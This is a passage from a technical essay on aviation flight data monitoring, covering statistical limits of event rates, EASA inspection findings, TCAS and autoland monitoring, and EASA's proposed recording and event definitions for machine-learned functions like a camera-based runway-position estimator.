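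A fall of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, but the program was also growing. Suppose 12.8% of the original members' approaches were unstable throughout. If newcomers flew 80% of the approaches in 2009 and had a rate of 2.4%, the combined rate would be 0.2 × 12.8% + 0.8 × 2.4% = 4.5%. The change in membership would then account for the whole improvement, without any crew flying better. Following the same operators from year to year would rule this out.

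Event rates also change with conditions unrelated to monitoring. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, analysts saw a rise in unstable approaches while airlines were flying altered schedules.

Even a real fall in events may not mean a similar fall in accidents. For unstable approaches, the number of accidents per flight is roughly

u × c × a,

where u is the probability that an approach is unstable, c is the probability that the crew continues to land instead of going around, and a is the probability that continuing ends in an accident. The C-FOQA figures show a decline in u. Darby noted a continuing concern that crews were not going around after unstable approaches, so c may have stayed high.

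The unstable approaches that remain may also be the worst ones. Suppose that 128 of every 1,000 approaches are unstable, that 8 of those are severe, and that a severe one is 100 times as risky as a mild one. The total risk is 120 × 1 + 8 × 100 = 920 units. If the airline reduces the number of unstable approaches to 45 but 8 are still severe, the total risk is 37 × 1 + 8 × 100 = 837 units. A 65% drop in unstable approaches would then reduce risk by only 9%.

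Fear of punishment can also lower event rates without making flying safer. Edmond Soliday, a former head of safety at United Airlines, warned in 2004 that a pilot not protected from punishment might begin to "manage the disc" that stores the recorder's data instead of the flight.

### Accident rates

In 2004 Stuart Matthews, then president of Flight Safety Foundation, said that data published in 1996 showed that the airlines that had used FOQA longest also had the best accident rates. Monitoring could explain this, but the early users included large, well-established airlines such as British Airways, which may have had better training, newer aircraft or stricter regulators. A safety-minded airline is also more likely to start a program.

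Other comparisons point the opposite way. In 2003, US corporate aircraft had 0.028 accidents per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 0.313 for scheduled US airlines, although corporate operators had hardly begun to use FOQA and several major airlines had programs. This gap is poor evidence of FOQA's effect because the two groups fly different aircraft on different routes. An airliner also carries far more people who might be seriously hurt in turbulence, and such an injury counts as an accident.

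Accidents are also too rare for most airlines to measure an effect. In the 1990s, an FAA contractor assumed a loss rate of two aircraft per million departures. To show that monitoring halves this rate, a researcher would need roughly 12 million departures with monitoring and 12 million without. The unmonitored group would have about 24 losses and the monitored group 12, a difference of about twice the typical chance variation. An airline with 50 aircraft would take about 220 years to make that many departures.

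The contractor did not try to measure the effect. It assumed that FOQA would reduce accident costs by 1% and calculated the savings, with each lost aircraft costing $150 million. Its annual estimates were:

| Aircraft in the program | Cost | Saved on fuel | Saved on engines | Saved on accidents | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | $483,500 | $145,800 | $300,000 | $49,500 | $11,800 |
| 50 | $759,000 | $486,000 | $1,000,000 | $165,000 | $892,000 |
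| 100 | $1,267,000 | $972,000 | $2,000,000 | $330,000 | $2,035,000 |

For a fleet of 50 aircraft, saving $165,000 a year through avoided accidents is equivalent to avoiding one loss in about 900 years. Fuel and engines account for 90% of the savings, and the program would pay for itself even if it prevented no accidents. By June 2004 the FAA had approved 14 FOQA programs and no airline had permanently ended one, but this is weaker evidence that the programs improve safety, because airlines might keep them to save money.

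A better test would compare similar operators that start monitoring at different times. Researchers could also compare operators of aircraft just above and just below the 27,000 kg limit in the European rules. ICAO has proposed extending its standard down to 15,000 kg, which would create a new group of operators to study before and after the change. An airline could also record and analyse its flights for a year before giving any feedback, to provide a baseline. None of these designs would be easy, because operators would have to share their event data, and some smaller operators already run voluntary programs.

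### EASA's findings on weak programs

An airline can have a program that meets the rules and still learn little from it. In its inspections, EASA found that programs varied greatly in effectiveness, and its *Regular update of the air operations rules* (2024) gives four examples.

| What the inspectors found | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The operator did not track how many flights it recovered | It could not say what share of its flights it monitored |
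| It used standard algorithms that did not match its own procedures | The results were not relevant to how its crews should fly |
| Some flight phases had no algorithm | The program could not detect events in those phases |
| Thresholds caught only very large deviations | There were too few events to calculate rates or trends |

The operator with the high thresholds could easily have mistaken its low event count for safe flying while smaller deviations were becoming more common. A low event rate means little unless the reader knows the thresholds and the share of flights covered.

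EASA ruled out inexperience as the explanation in most cases because large operators had been required to run programs for years. In 2019 it also evaluated how well operators knew and used the industry's good-practice documents, which are published on its page *European Operators Flight Data Monitoring forum (EOFDM)*. EASA concluded that many small and medium-sized operators could do little more than comply with the rules. They had few staff and limited technical knowledge, relied on predefined events and outsourced the processing. Inspectors often could not issue a formal finding against a weak program because the guidance set no minimum performance.

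In the inspection examples, some airlines with FDM programs barely monitor anything, so a comparison between airlines with and without FDM would probably underestimate what a good program can do. The examples do not show how common each weakness is.

EASA also assessed the likely effect of its amendments, but used judgement instead of accident data. It argued that the usual methods of risk assessment do not suit FDM, because analysing a flight afterwards cannot make that flight safer. Any benefit depends on the operator acting on the findings through other processes, such as safety management, maintenance and training.

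EASA therefore scored each option from −10 to +10. For safety, it gave +5 to amending the guidance and +1 to promoting the same measures as voluntary. EASA had assumed beforehand that no option would score outside −5 to +5, so the amendments received the highest score available. The scores record what the agency expected and why, but they do not measure how well FDM works.

### Pooled programs and rare problems

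Even a good program may not reveal a rare problem if the airline is small. Suppose a confusing approach procedure leads to a dangerous descent once in 200,000 flights across the industry. An airline that makes 55,000 flights a year has about a 3% chance of seeing it at least twice in one year, and a single case looks like one crew's mistake. Forty airlines of that size would together see about 11 cases a year. If most of those occurred at the same airport, an analyst with the combined data could notice the pattern.

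By 2004, US airlines had agreed in principle to combine de-identified data so that they and the FAA could look for national problems. The FAA launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) in 2007 to do this. By the late 2010s, its members included more than 40 airlines, which flew about 99% of US commercial airline operations. ASIAS combines their flight data with safety reports, radar tracks and weather data. EASA leads the European counterpart, Data4Safety. EASA's *Regular update of the air operations rules* (2025) lists the advent of large data exchange programs among the developments that its new guidance reflects.

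Public tracking data cannot replace these programs. Aircraft broadcast their positions, and several companies sell the data, but EASA points out that the broadcasts contain only a small part of what FDM uses. They don't include flap positions, for example.

Members also need to use the same definitions. If one airline checks whether an approach is stable at 1,000 feet and another at 500, the first will probably report more unstable approaches even if both fly equally well. Data4Safety published guidance in 2022 on identifying unstable approaches with flight data.

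### Ground-proximity warnings

FDM programs already record the outputs of some automated functions. A terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS), the modern form of ground-proximity warning, compares the aircraft's position and flight path with a stored terrain map and sounds a warning if the aircraft is heading too close to the ground. The recording typically contains the warning and the aircraft's position, height and descent rate.

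A TAWS can give an unwanted warning when the aircraft is safe, or fail to warn when it is in danger. To tell which warnings were unwanted, an analyst has to compare the flight path with the terrain and the published procedure. EOFDM recommends combining flight data with a terrain model to study approaches to airfields where these warnings are frequent.

An early ASIAS study found clusters of terrain warnings near San Francisco Bay. Controllers were directing aircraft over high ground at altitudes that were within the rules but low enough to set off the warnings. The warning system was working as designed, and the FAA solved the problem by changing the airspace so that aircraft crossed the high ground with more clearance.

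Pilots' reports alone might not have revealed the scale of such a problem. EOFDM observes that people tend to stop reporting a recurring issue after a couple of occurrences because they get used to it or assume it is already known. Flight data recordings capture the warnings however often they recur. However, searching the recordings for warnings can reveal only unwanted warnings, not missed ones. To find missed warnings, analysts would have to compare every flight's path with the terrain.

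### Collision-avoidance advisories

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon a collision could occur. If necessary, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to the pilot to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed. The aircraft records the advisory and its own movements afterwards. Some ground radars also receive the advisory.

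One aircraft's recording isn't enough to judge an advisory, because the danger depends on where the other aircraft was. EOFDM cites near misses as an example of incidents where flight data cannot show what happened. Analysts therefore combine flight data with radar tracks of both aircraft.

Monitoring in Europe revealed a problem with one advisory in TCAS version 7.0. The advisory told pilots to "adjust vertical speed", which always meant reducing it, but some pilots increased it and flew towards the other aircraft. The calculation was correct, but the instruction was easy to misunderstand. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "level off".

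Version 7.1 also corrected an error in the calculation. If one crew disobeyed its advisory and both aircraft descended together at nearly the same height, the older version could fail to reverse its advisories. This happened at Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002, when one crew followed its advisory to descend and the other, advised to climb, followed a controller's instruction to descend. The collision killed 71 people. Version 7.1 checks whether its own aircraft is following the advisory and can reverse the advisory if it isn't. European rules required airlines to fit the new version to existing aircraft by December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision.

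TCAS is perhaps the closest precedent for monitoring a learned function, because analysts judged the system's output, compared it with independent data and looked at what the pilots did next. The designers then changed the software. But much of the evidence about the reversal error came from accident investigations, so the case does not show that monitoring would have led to a correction without an accident.

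The misunderstood instruction also shows why approval tests need a check on how crews behave. After the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, EASA wrote that crews may behave differently in service from what the designer and the authorities expected. EASA considered it essential for operators to report such cases to the design approval holder.

### Automatic landing

An automatic landing system follows radio beams from the airport and lands the aircraft without the pilot steering. Under long-standing European guidance for low-visibility landings, airlines should keep 12 months of records on how many approaches using the system were satisfactory. Airlines sort the unsatisfactory ones by airport, aircraft and cause, which may be the aircraft's equipment, the ground equipment, an air traffic control instruction or something else. They also monitor how well the system performs on each aircraft.

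Sorting the failures this way helps distinguish a faulty system from a faulty input. In 1998 Flight Safety Foundation described a Boeing 747 that banked right and veered off the runway during an automatic approach. A departing aircraft had distorted the localizer signal, the radio beam that marks the runway's centreline. An airline that found several poor landings at one airport, by different aircraft, would have reason to check the beam before replacing any autopilots.

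Measurements from successful landings can reveal a problem sooner. Suppose a designer assumed that the touchdown point follows a bell curve with a mean of 450 metres past the runway threshold and a standard deviation of 90 metres. The chance of touching down beyond 900 metres is then about 0.3 in a million. If 400 landings in service average 480 metres, the 30-metre difference is more than six times the standard error of the average. With the same spread, the chance of a touchdown beyond 900 metres rises to about 1.5 in a million, five times the designer's figure. The airline can detect this increase in risk without a dangerous landing, provided that the bell curve holds for extreme values, which 400 landings cannot confirm.

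### Engine trend monitoring

Airlines use a similar method to check engines. They record the exhaust gas temperature, fuel flow and shaft speeds, usually during take-off and steady cruise. A model of a healthy engine supplies the temperature expected at the same power setting, altitude, speed and outside temperature. Engineers then track the difference:

r = T_recorded − T_expected.

Suppose r normally averages 5°C, with a standard deviation of 4°C from flight to flight, and then averages 17°C over ten flights. The uncertainty in a ten-flight average is about 1.3°C, so the 12°C rise is very unlikely to be chance. Threshold monitoring would not detect the rise if the engine were still well below its temperature limit. Engineers can inspect the engine for wear or damage and check the temperature sensor, since a faulty sensor could produce the same change.

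The General Accounting Office reported that FOQA gave some airlines more information about how hot an engine had become and for how long, which managers could use to decide whether the engine needed an overhaul. EASA considers predictive maintenance outside the scope of FDM, although both can use the same recordings.

Engine monitoring depends on knowing how a healthy engine should behave, which engineers can calculate from physics and test data. For automatic landings, they can measure where the wheels touched down. Without an equally trustworthy reference for the runway-position function, engineers could see that its outputs had changed but not whether they had become less accurate.

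## What regulators ask to be recorded from learned functions

EASA has suggested using FDM to monitor learned functions, though for a limited purpose. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024) gives the example of an airline that collects parameters from an AI-based system through its FDM program to "evaluate the use of the system by the end user". For the runway-position function, the end user is the pilot, so an airline that followed the example would study how crews respond to the estimate, such as whether they keep following it after the validity flag shows that it is unreliable.

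### Three purposes of recording

The example comes from a passage in which EASA distinguishes three purposes of recording.

| Purpose | Who does the work | What they want to know | Crash-protected recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring safe use | The airline, or a company acting for it | Are flights that use the function safe, and do the airline's safety measures work? | Not needed |
| Continuous safety assessment | The applicant, or a company acting for it | Does the function behave as expected, and do the assumptions behind its approval still hold? | Not needed |
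| Accident and incident investigation | Official safety investigators | What sequence of events led to the accident or incident? | Needed if the function is on an aircraft |

The applicant is the company that seeks approval for the design. Once it has the approval, it becomes the design approval holder.

Suppose the function places an aircraft 30 metres to the left of its true position in low sun, and the crew notices and lands by eye. The airline would want to know how quickly the crew noticed and whether its training had prepared them, while the designer would want to know whether low sun was more common than assumed and whether the error was larger than those in the designer's own tests. Investigators would normally get involved only if the approach had ended in an accident or serious incident.

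EASA limits the investigation purpose to official safety investigations, which aim to prevent accidents rather than establish who was responsible, although a court may still demand the data.

One recording installation may serve more than one purpose. EASA often prefers the function to send its data to a dedicated recorder instead of storing the data itself. A fault in the function is then less likely to damage the evidence of that fault.

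The FDM example applies only to the first purpose, the airline's monitoring, so it does not fully support the argument from precedent. However, EASA lists the same data for the airline's monitoring and the designer's continuous safety assessment, with a separate list for investigations. The airline and the designer could therefore use the same routine recordings, though they would analyse them differently.

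### Choosing the data before approval

EASA expresses its expectations as numbered objectives for the applicant. Two of them concern continuous safety assessment.

Under Objective SA-02, the applicant identifies the data the aircraft needs to record for this assessment. The data should reveal problems or declining performance that might erode safety margins, and let the designer check its assumptions, especially those about the operational design domain (ODD). The applicant should also protect the integrity of the data.

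FDM analysts usually start from the parameters that the aircraft already records and work out what they can detect with them. Under SA-02, the applicant instead starts from its assumptions and works out which data would test them. In the runway-position example, the applicant assumed that 10% of images would be taken in low sun. An engineer can calculate the sun's height and direction from the time and the aircraft's position and heading, which ordinary flight recordings typically include. Image brightness and contrast would be new parameters.

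Under Objective SA-03, the applicant should define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance. FDM programs already use metrics and thresholds, but they don't normally compare the results with the assumptions behind an aircraft's approval.

The evaluation period matters as much as the threshold. Suppose the metric is the share of approaches flown in low sun, the target is 10%, and the threshold for action is 15%. If the true share is 10% and approaches are independent, a sample of 100 approaches will exceed the threshold by chance about 4% of the time. A sample of 1,000 will almost never exceed it by chance. But 1,000 approaches flown in December could exceed it because the winter sun is low, so this metric needs an evaluation period of about a year. A check for a dirty or failing camera needs a much shorter period.

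EASA anticipates that if the metric crosses its threshold, the designer could update the original safety analysis with in-service data. In the earlier low-sun example, the expected rate of poor estimates would almost double. The designer would then check whether the function still met its safety objectives. Setting the threshold before approval makes it harder for the designer to choose a lenient one after seeing the results.

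For aircraft, EASA suggests that applicants could implement SA-03 through candidate certification maintenance requirements. These are periodic checks that a designer proposes during certification because its safety analysis depends on them, typically to find failures that would otherwise stay hidden. Distribution shift resembles a hidden failure, since pilots may see nothing unusual when low-sun approaches become more common.

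Once an authority accepts a check on a learned function as a certification maintenance requirement, the check becomes one of the design's airworthiness limitations, and operators have to carry it out. An airline might then have to supply the data for a drift check, whereas today it can usually choose whether to collect the function's outputs.

### Monitoring inputs, outputs and confidence

EASA's guidance on explainability for engineers, authorities and investigators contains five further objectives. EASA expects this guidance to apply at every level of automation, with the demands depending mainly on how critical the function is. The runway-position function is therefore not exempt just because it only advises the pilot.

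| Objective | What the applicant should provide | What it adds to present FDM practice |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-05 | Monitoring of whether inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution | A comparison between the conditions met in service and those assumed at approval |
| EXP-06 | Monitoring of whether outputs stay within specified performance boundaries | Exceedances for the function as well as for the crew and aircraft |
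| EXP-07 | Monitoring of whether confidence in the outputs stays within a specified level | A graded measure of confidence, where conventional systems often supply only a validity flag |
| EXP-08 | The results of these three kinds of monitoring, included in the recorded data | A record of the monitors' own performance, which analysts can check later |
| EXP-09 | Means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the function's behaviour | Inputs to the function, which may be far larger than ordinary flight parameters |

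EXP-05 combines two tasks, checking range and checking distribution. Equipment on the aircraft can check range one image at a time. If the ODD excludes snow, for example, a single picture of a snow-covered runway shows a departure from it. Checking distribution requires many images. An aircraft that makes four approaches a day needs about eight months to complete 1,000. A fleet of 50 such aircraft needs five days, but five days cannot represent a whole year. To check distribution properly, the designer needs data from many aircraft over a long period, and FDM programs already collect data this way.

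EASA's EXP-05 applies to the design of the system itself, but part of the work would be easier to do on the ground. The aircraft could record the conditions of each approach, and the designer could combine the records later. As with event rates, this requires data from uneventful approaches too.

EXP-06 is hard to satisfy without a reference to compare the output against. EASA asks for performance to be monitored but does not specify how the applicant should measure it. A basic monitor would check whether the output is plausible, for example by flagging a position estimate that moves the aircraft 40 metres sideways between two frames. It would miss an estimate that is consistently wrong by 40 metres. Detecting that error requires an independent position or some other trustworthy comparison.

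EXP-07 relies on another objective, EXP-04, under which the system should indicate its level of confidence in each output, based on measurements or a calculation of uncertainty. EASA includes this objective because the outputs may not always be fully reliable. The confidence level may also be unreliable, since a network can be wrong about a runway and still report high confidence. EXP-07 would not catch such an error by itself, so a separate check on performance is still needed.

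Recording the monitors' results under EXP-08 would help analysts find approaches where the position estimate was badly wrong while the confidence was high. Analysts can count these failures if they know the true position on a sample of approaches and have the monitors' results from all of them, not only those with an alarm.

### Recording enough to explain a deviation

EXP-09 is the broadest of the recording objectives. In it, EASA asks for data that can explain both the function's behaviour and its interactions with the pilot. EASA also lists the evidence of compliance it expects to accept.

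Recording should start automatically no later than when the function starts operating, and continue for as long as it operates. Recording only during operation would save a lot of storage space for a function used only on approach, but it would leave out approaches on which the crew never switched the function on. Analysts would still need ordinary FDM data to count those.

For routine monitoring, the recording should contain enough information to:

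- identify each deviation, when it happened and, where applicable, how severe it was;
- reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs during the deviation and, as far as possible, before it;
- follow trends in deviations over longer periods.

FDM programs already do something similar for crews and conventional systems. With a camera-based function, the inputs are difficult to reconstruct. The aircraft has to buffer recent images continuously and save them once a monitor detects a problem, so that the recording includes the period before the deviation. With the image size and frame rate assumed earlier, the network's input for 30 seconds before a deviation and 30 seconds during it would take up about 470 megabytes, roughly 170 times as much as the data from a two-hour flight recorded in a 256-word data frame.

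EASA's wording also leaves some doubt about which inputs it means. It refers to inputs to the AI-based system, which includes the conventional software that prepares each picture for the network. Recording the full camera pictures that this software receives would take up about 11 gigabytes for the same minute, but it could reveal an error in the preparation software that the network's input might not. EASA gives no sampling rate, image resolution or compression limit, so applicants would probably have to agree on these in each project.

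EASA also expects authorised users to have timely and complete access to the recorded data, the tools and documentation to convert the data into an understandable form, and a way to collect and process them over long periods. A good FDM program meets similar conditions, but for a learned function the applicant has to provide the means of meeting them. That could help small airlines, which might otherwise receive a file that only the function's designer can decode.

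For an accident investigation, EASA wants enough data to reconstruct the function's inputs and outputs accurately, find any unexpected behaviour, and identify when communication or cooperation with the user broke down. This might require voice recordings or images of the user's actions. The memory storing this data should survive a crash and keep its contents for a long time without electrical power, and investigators should be able to find and read it.

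EASA sets no minimum duration for these recordings. If it required the FDR's 25 hours, recording the network's uncompressed input throughout every flight would take about 700 gigabytes of crash-protected memory. But recording is required only while the function operates. If that were three minutes of each two-hour flight, 25 hours of flying would produce about 18 gigabytes, which is considerably easier to protect.

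### Who may use the data

EASA refers to people "entitled to access and use" the recordings but does not specify who they are. In an airline's FDM program, the agreement with its pilots usually specifies this. Continuous safety assessment also involves the designer, which may want data from many airlines, each with its own agreement.

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, a federation of pilots' unions, argues that operational data generated by pilots should be protected from punitive and commercial use. It wants the data's use to be limited to the originally certified system and subject to pilots' specific collective consent, and it wants pilots to be compensated for any commercial benefit.

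Under those conditions, a designer could probably use approach images to check whether the approved runway-position function still worked as expected. The conditions would not allow the designer to use the same images to train a new product for sale. Retraining the existing function to correct a weakness in low sun would be a harder case, because it would improve safety but also produce a model that the authority had not certified. Airlines and designers would do well to settle this in advance, since a union that objects to retraining might otherwise refuse consent to the monitoring too.

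### What is binding today

In the EU, the most relevant binding duties are general. Airlines that operate large aeroplanes must run FDM programs, large aeroplanes must carry crash-protected recorders, and design approval holders must collect and analyse data about their products in service. These duties apply whether engineers wrote a function's rules or trained it on data, but they do not specify what an aircraft should record from a neural network.

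The SA and EXP objectives are guidance, and EASA states that they are not yet definitive or detailed. But EASA may refer to them in a certification review item, a document it uses to settle with an applicant how a particular design should comply. A company seeking approval for a learned function could therefore face these objectives before they appear in any regulation.

For now, EASA also does not accept learned components that need either of the two highest assurance levels, which require the strictest development processes. It intends to revisit this limit as it gains experience with machine learning. Recordings from the first approved functions would be a source of that experience, so companies that want to build more critical functions have a reason to support monitoring.

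The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act is binding law, but its record-keeping requirement applies to aircraft equipment only indirectly. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, partly so that providers can monitor their products after sale and users can monitor them in operation. These aims closely match EASA's purposes for designers and airlines. Under Article 108, lawmakers must take Article 12 and related requirements into account when they write aviation rules on AI. Until they do, the Act does not specify which parameters an airline or manufacturer must record.

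### The rules that EASA has proposed

EASA has begun writing those rules. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the project's terms of reference, bases the work on the second issue of the concept paper. The two main steps are to create a general framework for all of aviation and then to change the rules for each branch.

EASA published the general framework as Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 on November 10, 2025. It consists of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, which are non-binding technical standards that EASA can adopt itself. EASA told Halldale that organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records to support "oversight, investigations, and continuous safety improvement". Models could not learn during operation, and companies would introduce updates through a controlled and documented process.

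The proposal keeps the main ideas behind EASA's recording objectives: monitoring in service, comparison with defined indicators, and records for investigators. In describing it, EASA does not mention FDM or a division of the work between airlines and designers. This is unsurprising, since the framework also covers air traffic control and airports, which have no FDM programs.

If EASA wants to give FDM a formal role, the second step is the more natural place to do so. The terms of reference list the EU's regulations on initial airworthiness and air operations among those that EASA intends to amend. The air operations regulation contains the FDM requirement, but EASA may seek to amend the regulation without changing that requirement. To amend either regulation, EASA must submit an opinion to the European Commission, which adopts the binding text.

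EASA asked for comments on the first proposal by February 10, 2026, according to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a 120magl blog post for drone pilots. The second proposal was due in 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). In September 2026, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* described the agency as moving towards domain-specific requirements, which are the subject of the second proposal. The wider phase of consolidating guidance and rules runs until 2027 in the plan presented in Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*.

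In the meantime, EASA advises other countries' authorities, in a September 2026 conference paper, to ask applicants about post-deployment monitoring before discussing the detailed route to approval. At that stage, an applicant can still add a recorder connection or a monitoring output to the design. The same change could be expensive after certification.

### The third issue of the concept paper

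EASA is also revising the concept paper. It published the proposed third issue on June 3, 2026, and consultation closed on August 12. EASA says the draft's new material on advanced automation covers operations in which the human user may be remote or absent.

The FDM example would mean something different if no pilot were involved in operating the system, because the airline could not evaluate how a pilot uses it. The airline would instead monitor the system's own behaviour, which EASA has so far treated mainly as the designer's concern. Since the airline would still be responsible for operating safely, monitoring use would become harder to separate from monitoring performance.

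*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters, reports that continuous risk assessment after entry into service remains part of the framework. The post also describes a provision for "shadow operations", in which a system runs during real operations to gather data. For the runway-position function, this could mean processing images on ordinary approaches without showing its estimates to the crew. Before anyone relies on the function, the designer could then measure how often low sun occurs, but would not learn how crews respond to the estimates, so monitoring would still have to continue after approval.

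Overall, the draft therefore moves towards more use of operational data. The final issue will show whether EASA keeps the FDM example and the three purposes of recording as they were in 2024.

### Industry standards and the FAA

Applicants will also need more detailed technical methods than EASA's objectives provide. A joint working group of SAE and EUROCAE, two aviation standards bodies, has been preparing a standard for aeronautical products that use AI (SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324). In its 2024 concept paper, EASA expected to use the group's work to complete its list of acceptable methods.

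An industry standard gains regulatory weight when an authority accepts it as a way to comply, as both EASA and the FAA have done with the main standard for conventional avionics software. Even then, a standard for developing products mainly affects designers. It could lead them to provide monitoring outputs, but regulators would need a separate operating rule to make airlines retrieve and analyse the data.

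In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which is a plan and not a rule, the FAA distinguishes systems that engineers train and then freeze from systems that keep learning in operation, and favours introducing AI step by step. Learned functions, as the term is used here, are the frozen kind. The FAA was due to present its progress on AI, alongside the SAE and EUROCAE group, at a conference in Cologne in August 2025, according to the agenda published by EASA (2025).

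The FDM example would also work differently in the United States, where FOQA programs are voluntary. An airline without a program would have no existing process for collecting a learned function's outputs. To get those data from every aircraft with the function, the FAA could make recording and reporting a condition of the function's approval, but airlines might then ask for the same protection from enforcement that they receive under FOQA.

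## Defining events for a learned function's inputs and outputs

An analyst can define events for the runway-position function as for approach speed, with a threshold and a minimum duration. Inputs and outputs need separate events because unusual images and wrong estimates do not always occur together.

The formulas below use the aircraft's sideways distance from the runway centreline, positive to the right. Formulas for height would be similar. Let ŷ(t) be the network's unsmoothed estimate of this distance at time t, and let σ(t) be the uncertainty the function reports with it. Let v(t) be the aircraft's sideways speed, which the inertial system measures without using the camera.

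### Input events

Suppose the approved range of condition j in the ODD runs from a_j to b_j. An outside-ODD event occurs when the condition's value c_j(t) leaves that range:

c_j(t) < a_j or c_j(t) > b_j, for at least one j.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sets ranges of this kind for a network that detects runways in images. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a glide path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and banked no more than 10 degrees. The operational design domain also requires clear daylight, but the images came without weather data, so the monitor checked only position and attitude. An airline's analyst could add the weather and the sun's position after a flight.

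The event's usefulness depends on the ranges that define it. Only about 64% of the 12,212 training images were inside the ODD, and the researchers removed the rest before training. If they had kept them, many images outside the ODD would have resembled the network's training data. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), a preprint, proposes writing an ODD as a table of conditions with their ranges and distributions. An analyst could turn such a table into events almost directly, using the two ends of each range as thresholds and each distribution as a baseline for comparing whole fleets.

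A high-score event occurs when the out-of-distribution score exceeds a threshold:

s(t) > θ_s.

Dario and colleagues measured four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. They flagged an image if any property was extreme compared with the training images. One way to turn this into a score is

s = max_j |2F_j − 1|,

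where F_j is the share of training images with a lower value of property j. An image that is average in every respect scores about 0, and one that is brighter than 99.5% of the training images scores at least 0.99. A threshold of 0.99 flags the most extreme 1% for each property, and therefore at most 4% of the training images.

An autoencoder's reconstruction error can also serve as the score. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes an avionics function that identifies the type of lamp connected to it from the lamp's current and voltage. An autoencoder first tries to reconstruct the measured curve, and the function identifies the lamp only if the error is small enough. This check matters because the paper's safety analysis found that treating another device as a lamp could start a fire.

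### Output events

A low-confidence event occurs when the reported uncertainty is too large:

σ(t) > θ_σ.

This works only if the uncertainty is realistic. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma et al., 2026) describes a way to add uncertainty estimates to a network already trained to locate keypoints, such as the four corners of a runway. The method leaves the network's predicted positions unchanged, so a designer might not have to validate them again. In tests on photographs of people, large errors were more common than a bell curve predicts. If the same is true of runways, a designer who assumes a bell curve will underestimate how often the function makes large errors.

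A more demanding version of the event occurs when the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the largest tolerable error. The protection level is a bound on the error that holds with a stated probability even if the system has failed to detect a faulty measurement. Satellite navigation already relies on such bounds.

Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, calculated these levels for a simulated approach that used only the runway's four corners. Two kilometres out, the bounds on the sideways and height errors were 24 to 52 metres when the system estimated the aircraft's attitude from the same image, and about 2.5 and 6 metres when another instrument supplied it. With an alert limit of 15 metres, the first design would produce a low-confidence event on every approach at that distance, while the second would produce none.

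A jump event compares two successive estimates, Δt apart, after subtracting the aircraft's real movement:

|ŷ(t) − ŷ(t − Δt) − v(t)Δt| > θ_J.

An aircraft drifting sideways at 3 metres per second moves 0.3 metres between frames a tenth of a second apart. If the estimate moves 12 metres in that time, the other 11.7 metres come from error in at least one of the two frames. An FDM program that records the estimate four times a second could miss a jump that lasts a single frame. Equipment on the aircraft would therefore have to calculate the difference for every frame and record the largest value each second.

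A disagreement event needs a reference position y_ref(t) from a source other than the camera. The error is e(t) = ŷ(t) − y_ref(t), and two tests are useful:

|e(t)| > θ_e,

|e(t)| / √(σ(t)² + σ_ref²) > k,

where σ_ref is the uncertainty of the reference. The first test finds errors large enough to matter to the flight. The second finds errors that are large compared with the uncertainty that the function reported. Suppose the estimate is 30 metres off and σ_ref is 4 metres. If the function reported an uncertainty of 3 metres, the ratio is 30/5 = 6, and the function was badly overconfident. If it reported 20 metres, the ratio is about 1.5, and the crew had fair warning.

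A crew-override event occurs when the display shows the aircraft well to one side of the centreline and the crew does not steer back. If ŷ_d(t) is the displayed distance, the conditions are

|ŷ_d(t)| > θ_d and ŷ_d(t) × v(t) ≥ 0.

The product is negative when the aircraft is moving towards the displayed centreline and positive when it is moving away. Switching the display off during the approach could also count as an override. The gatekeeper may have to ask the pilots whether they distrusted the estimate, had not noticed it or were looking out of the window.

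The thresholds and durations in this example set are invented.

| Event | Threshold | Minimum duration | Where to calculate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the ODD | Bank angle above 10°, for example | 2 s | On the ground, where analysts can add weather and sun position |
| High out-of-distribution score | 0.99 | 2 s | On the aircraft, which has every image |
| Low confidence | Uncertainty of 8 m | 1 s | On the ground |
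| Jump | 5 m more than the real movement | None | On the aircraft, at the full frame rate |
| Disagreement | Error of 15 m | 1 s | On the ground |
| Crew override | Displayed distance of 15 m and not shrinking | 5 s | On the ground |

### Finding the true position after the flight

Many aircraft already record a satellite position, and analysts can combine it with the surveyed coordinates of the runway. Let Δe and Δn be the aircraft's distances east and north of the point where the centreline crosses the runway threshold, and let ψ be the runway's direction, measured clockwise from true north. The aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline is then

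y_ref = Δe cos ψ − Δn sin ψ.

Suppose a runway points 30° east of north and the aircraft is 980 metres west and 1,737 metres south of the threshold. Then y_ref = −980 × 0.866 + 1,737 × 0.5 = 19.8 metres, which puts the aircraft to the right of the centreline. If the network's estimate was 10 metres to the left, its error was about 30 metres.

Where the runway has an instrument landing system, the localizer beam provides a second reference. The aircraft records its angle δ from the beam, and its distance D from the localizer antenna follows from the satellite position:

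y_ref = D tan δ.

If the antenna stands 300 metres beyond the far end of a 3,000-metre runway, the aircraft in the example is about 5,294 metres from it. A recorded angle of 0.21° then means the aircraft is 19.4 metres to the right, which agrees with the satellite position to within half a metre. The glideslope beam can also provide a reference for height, where satellite positions are usually less accurate.

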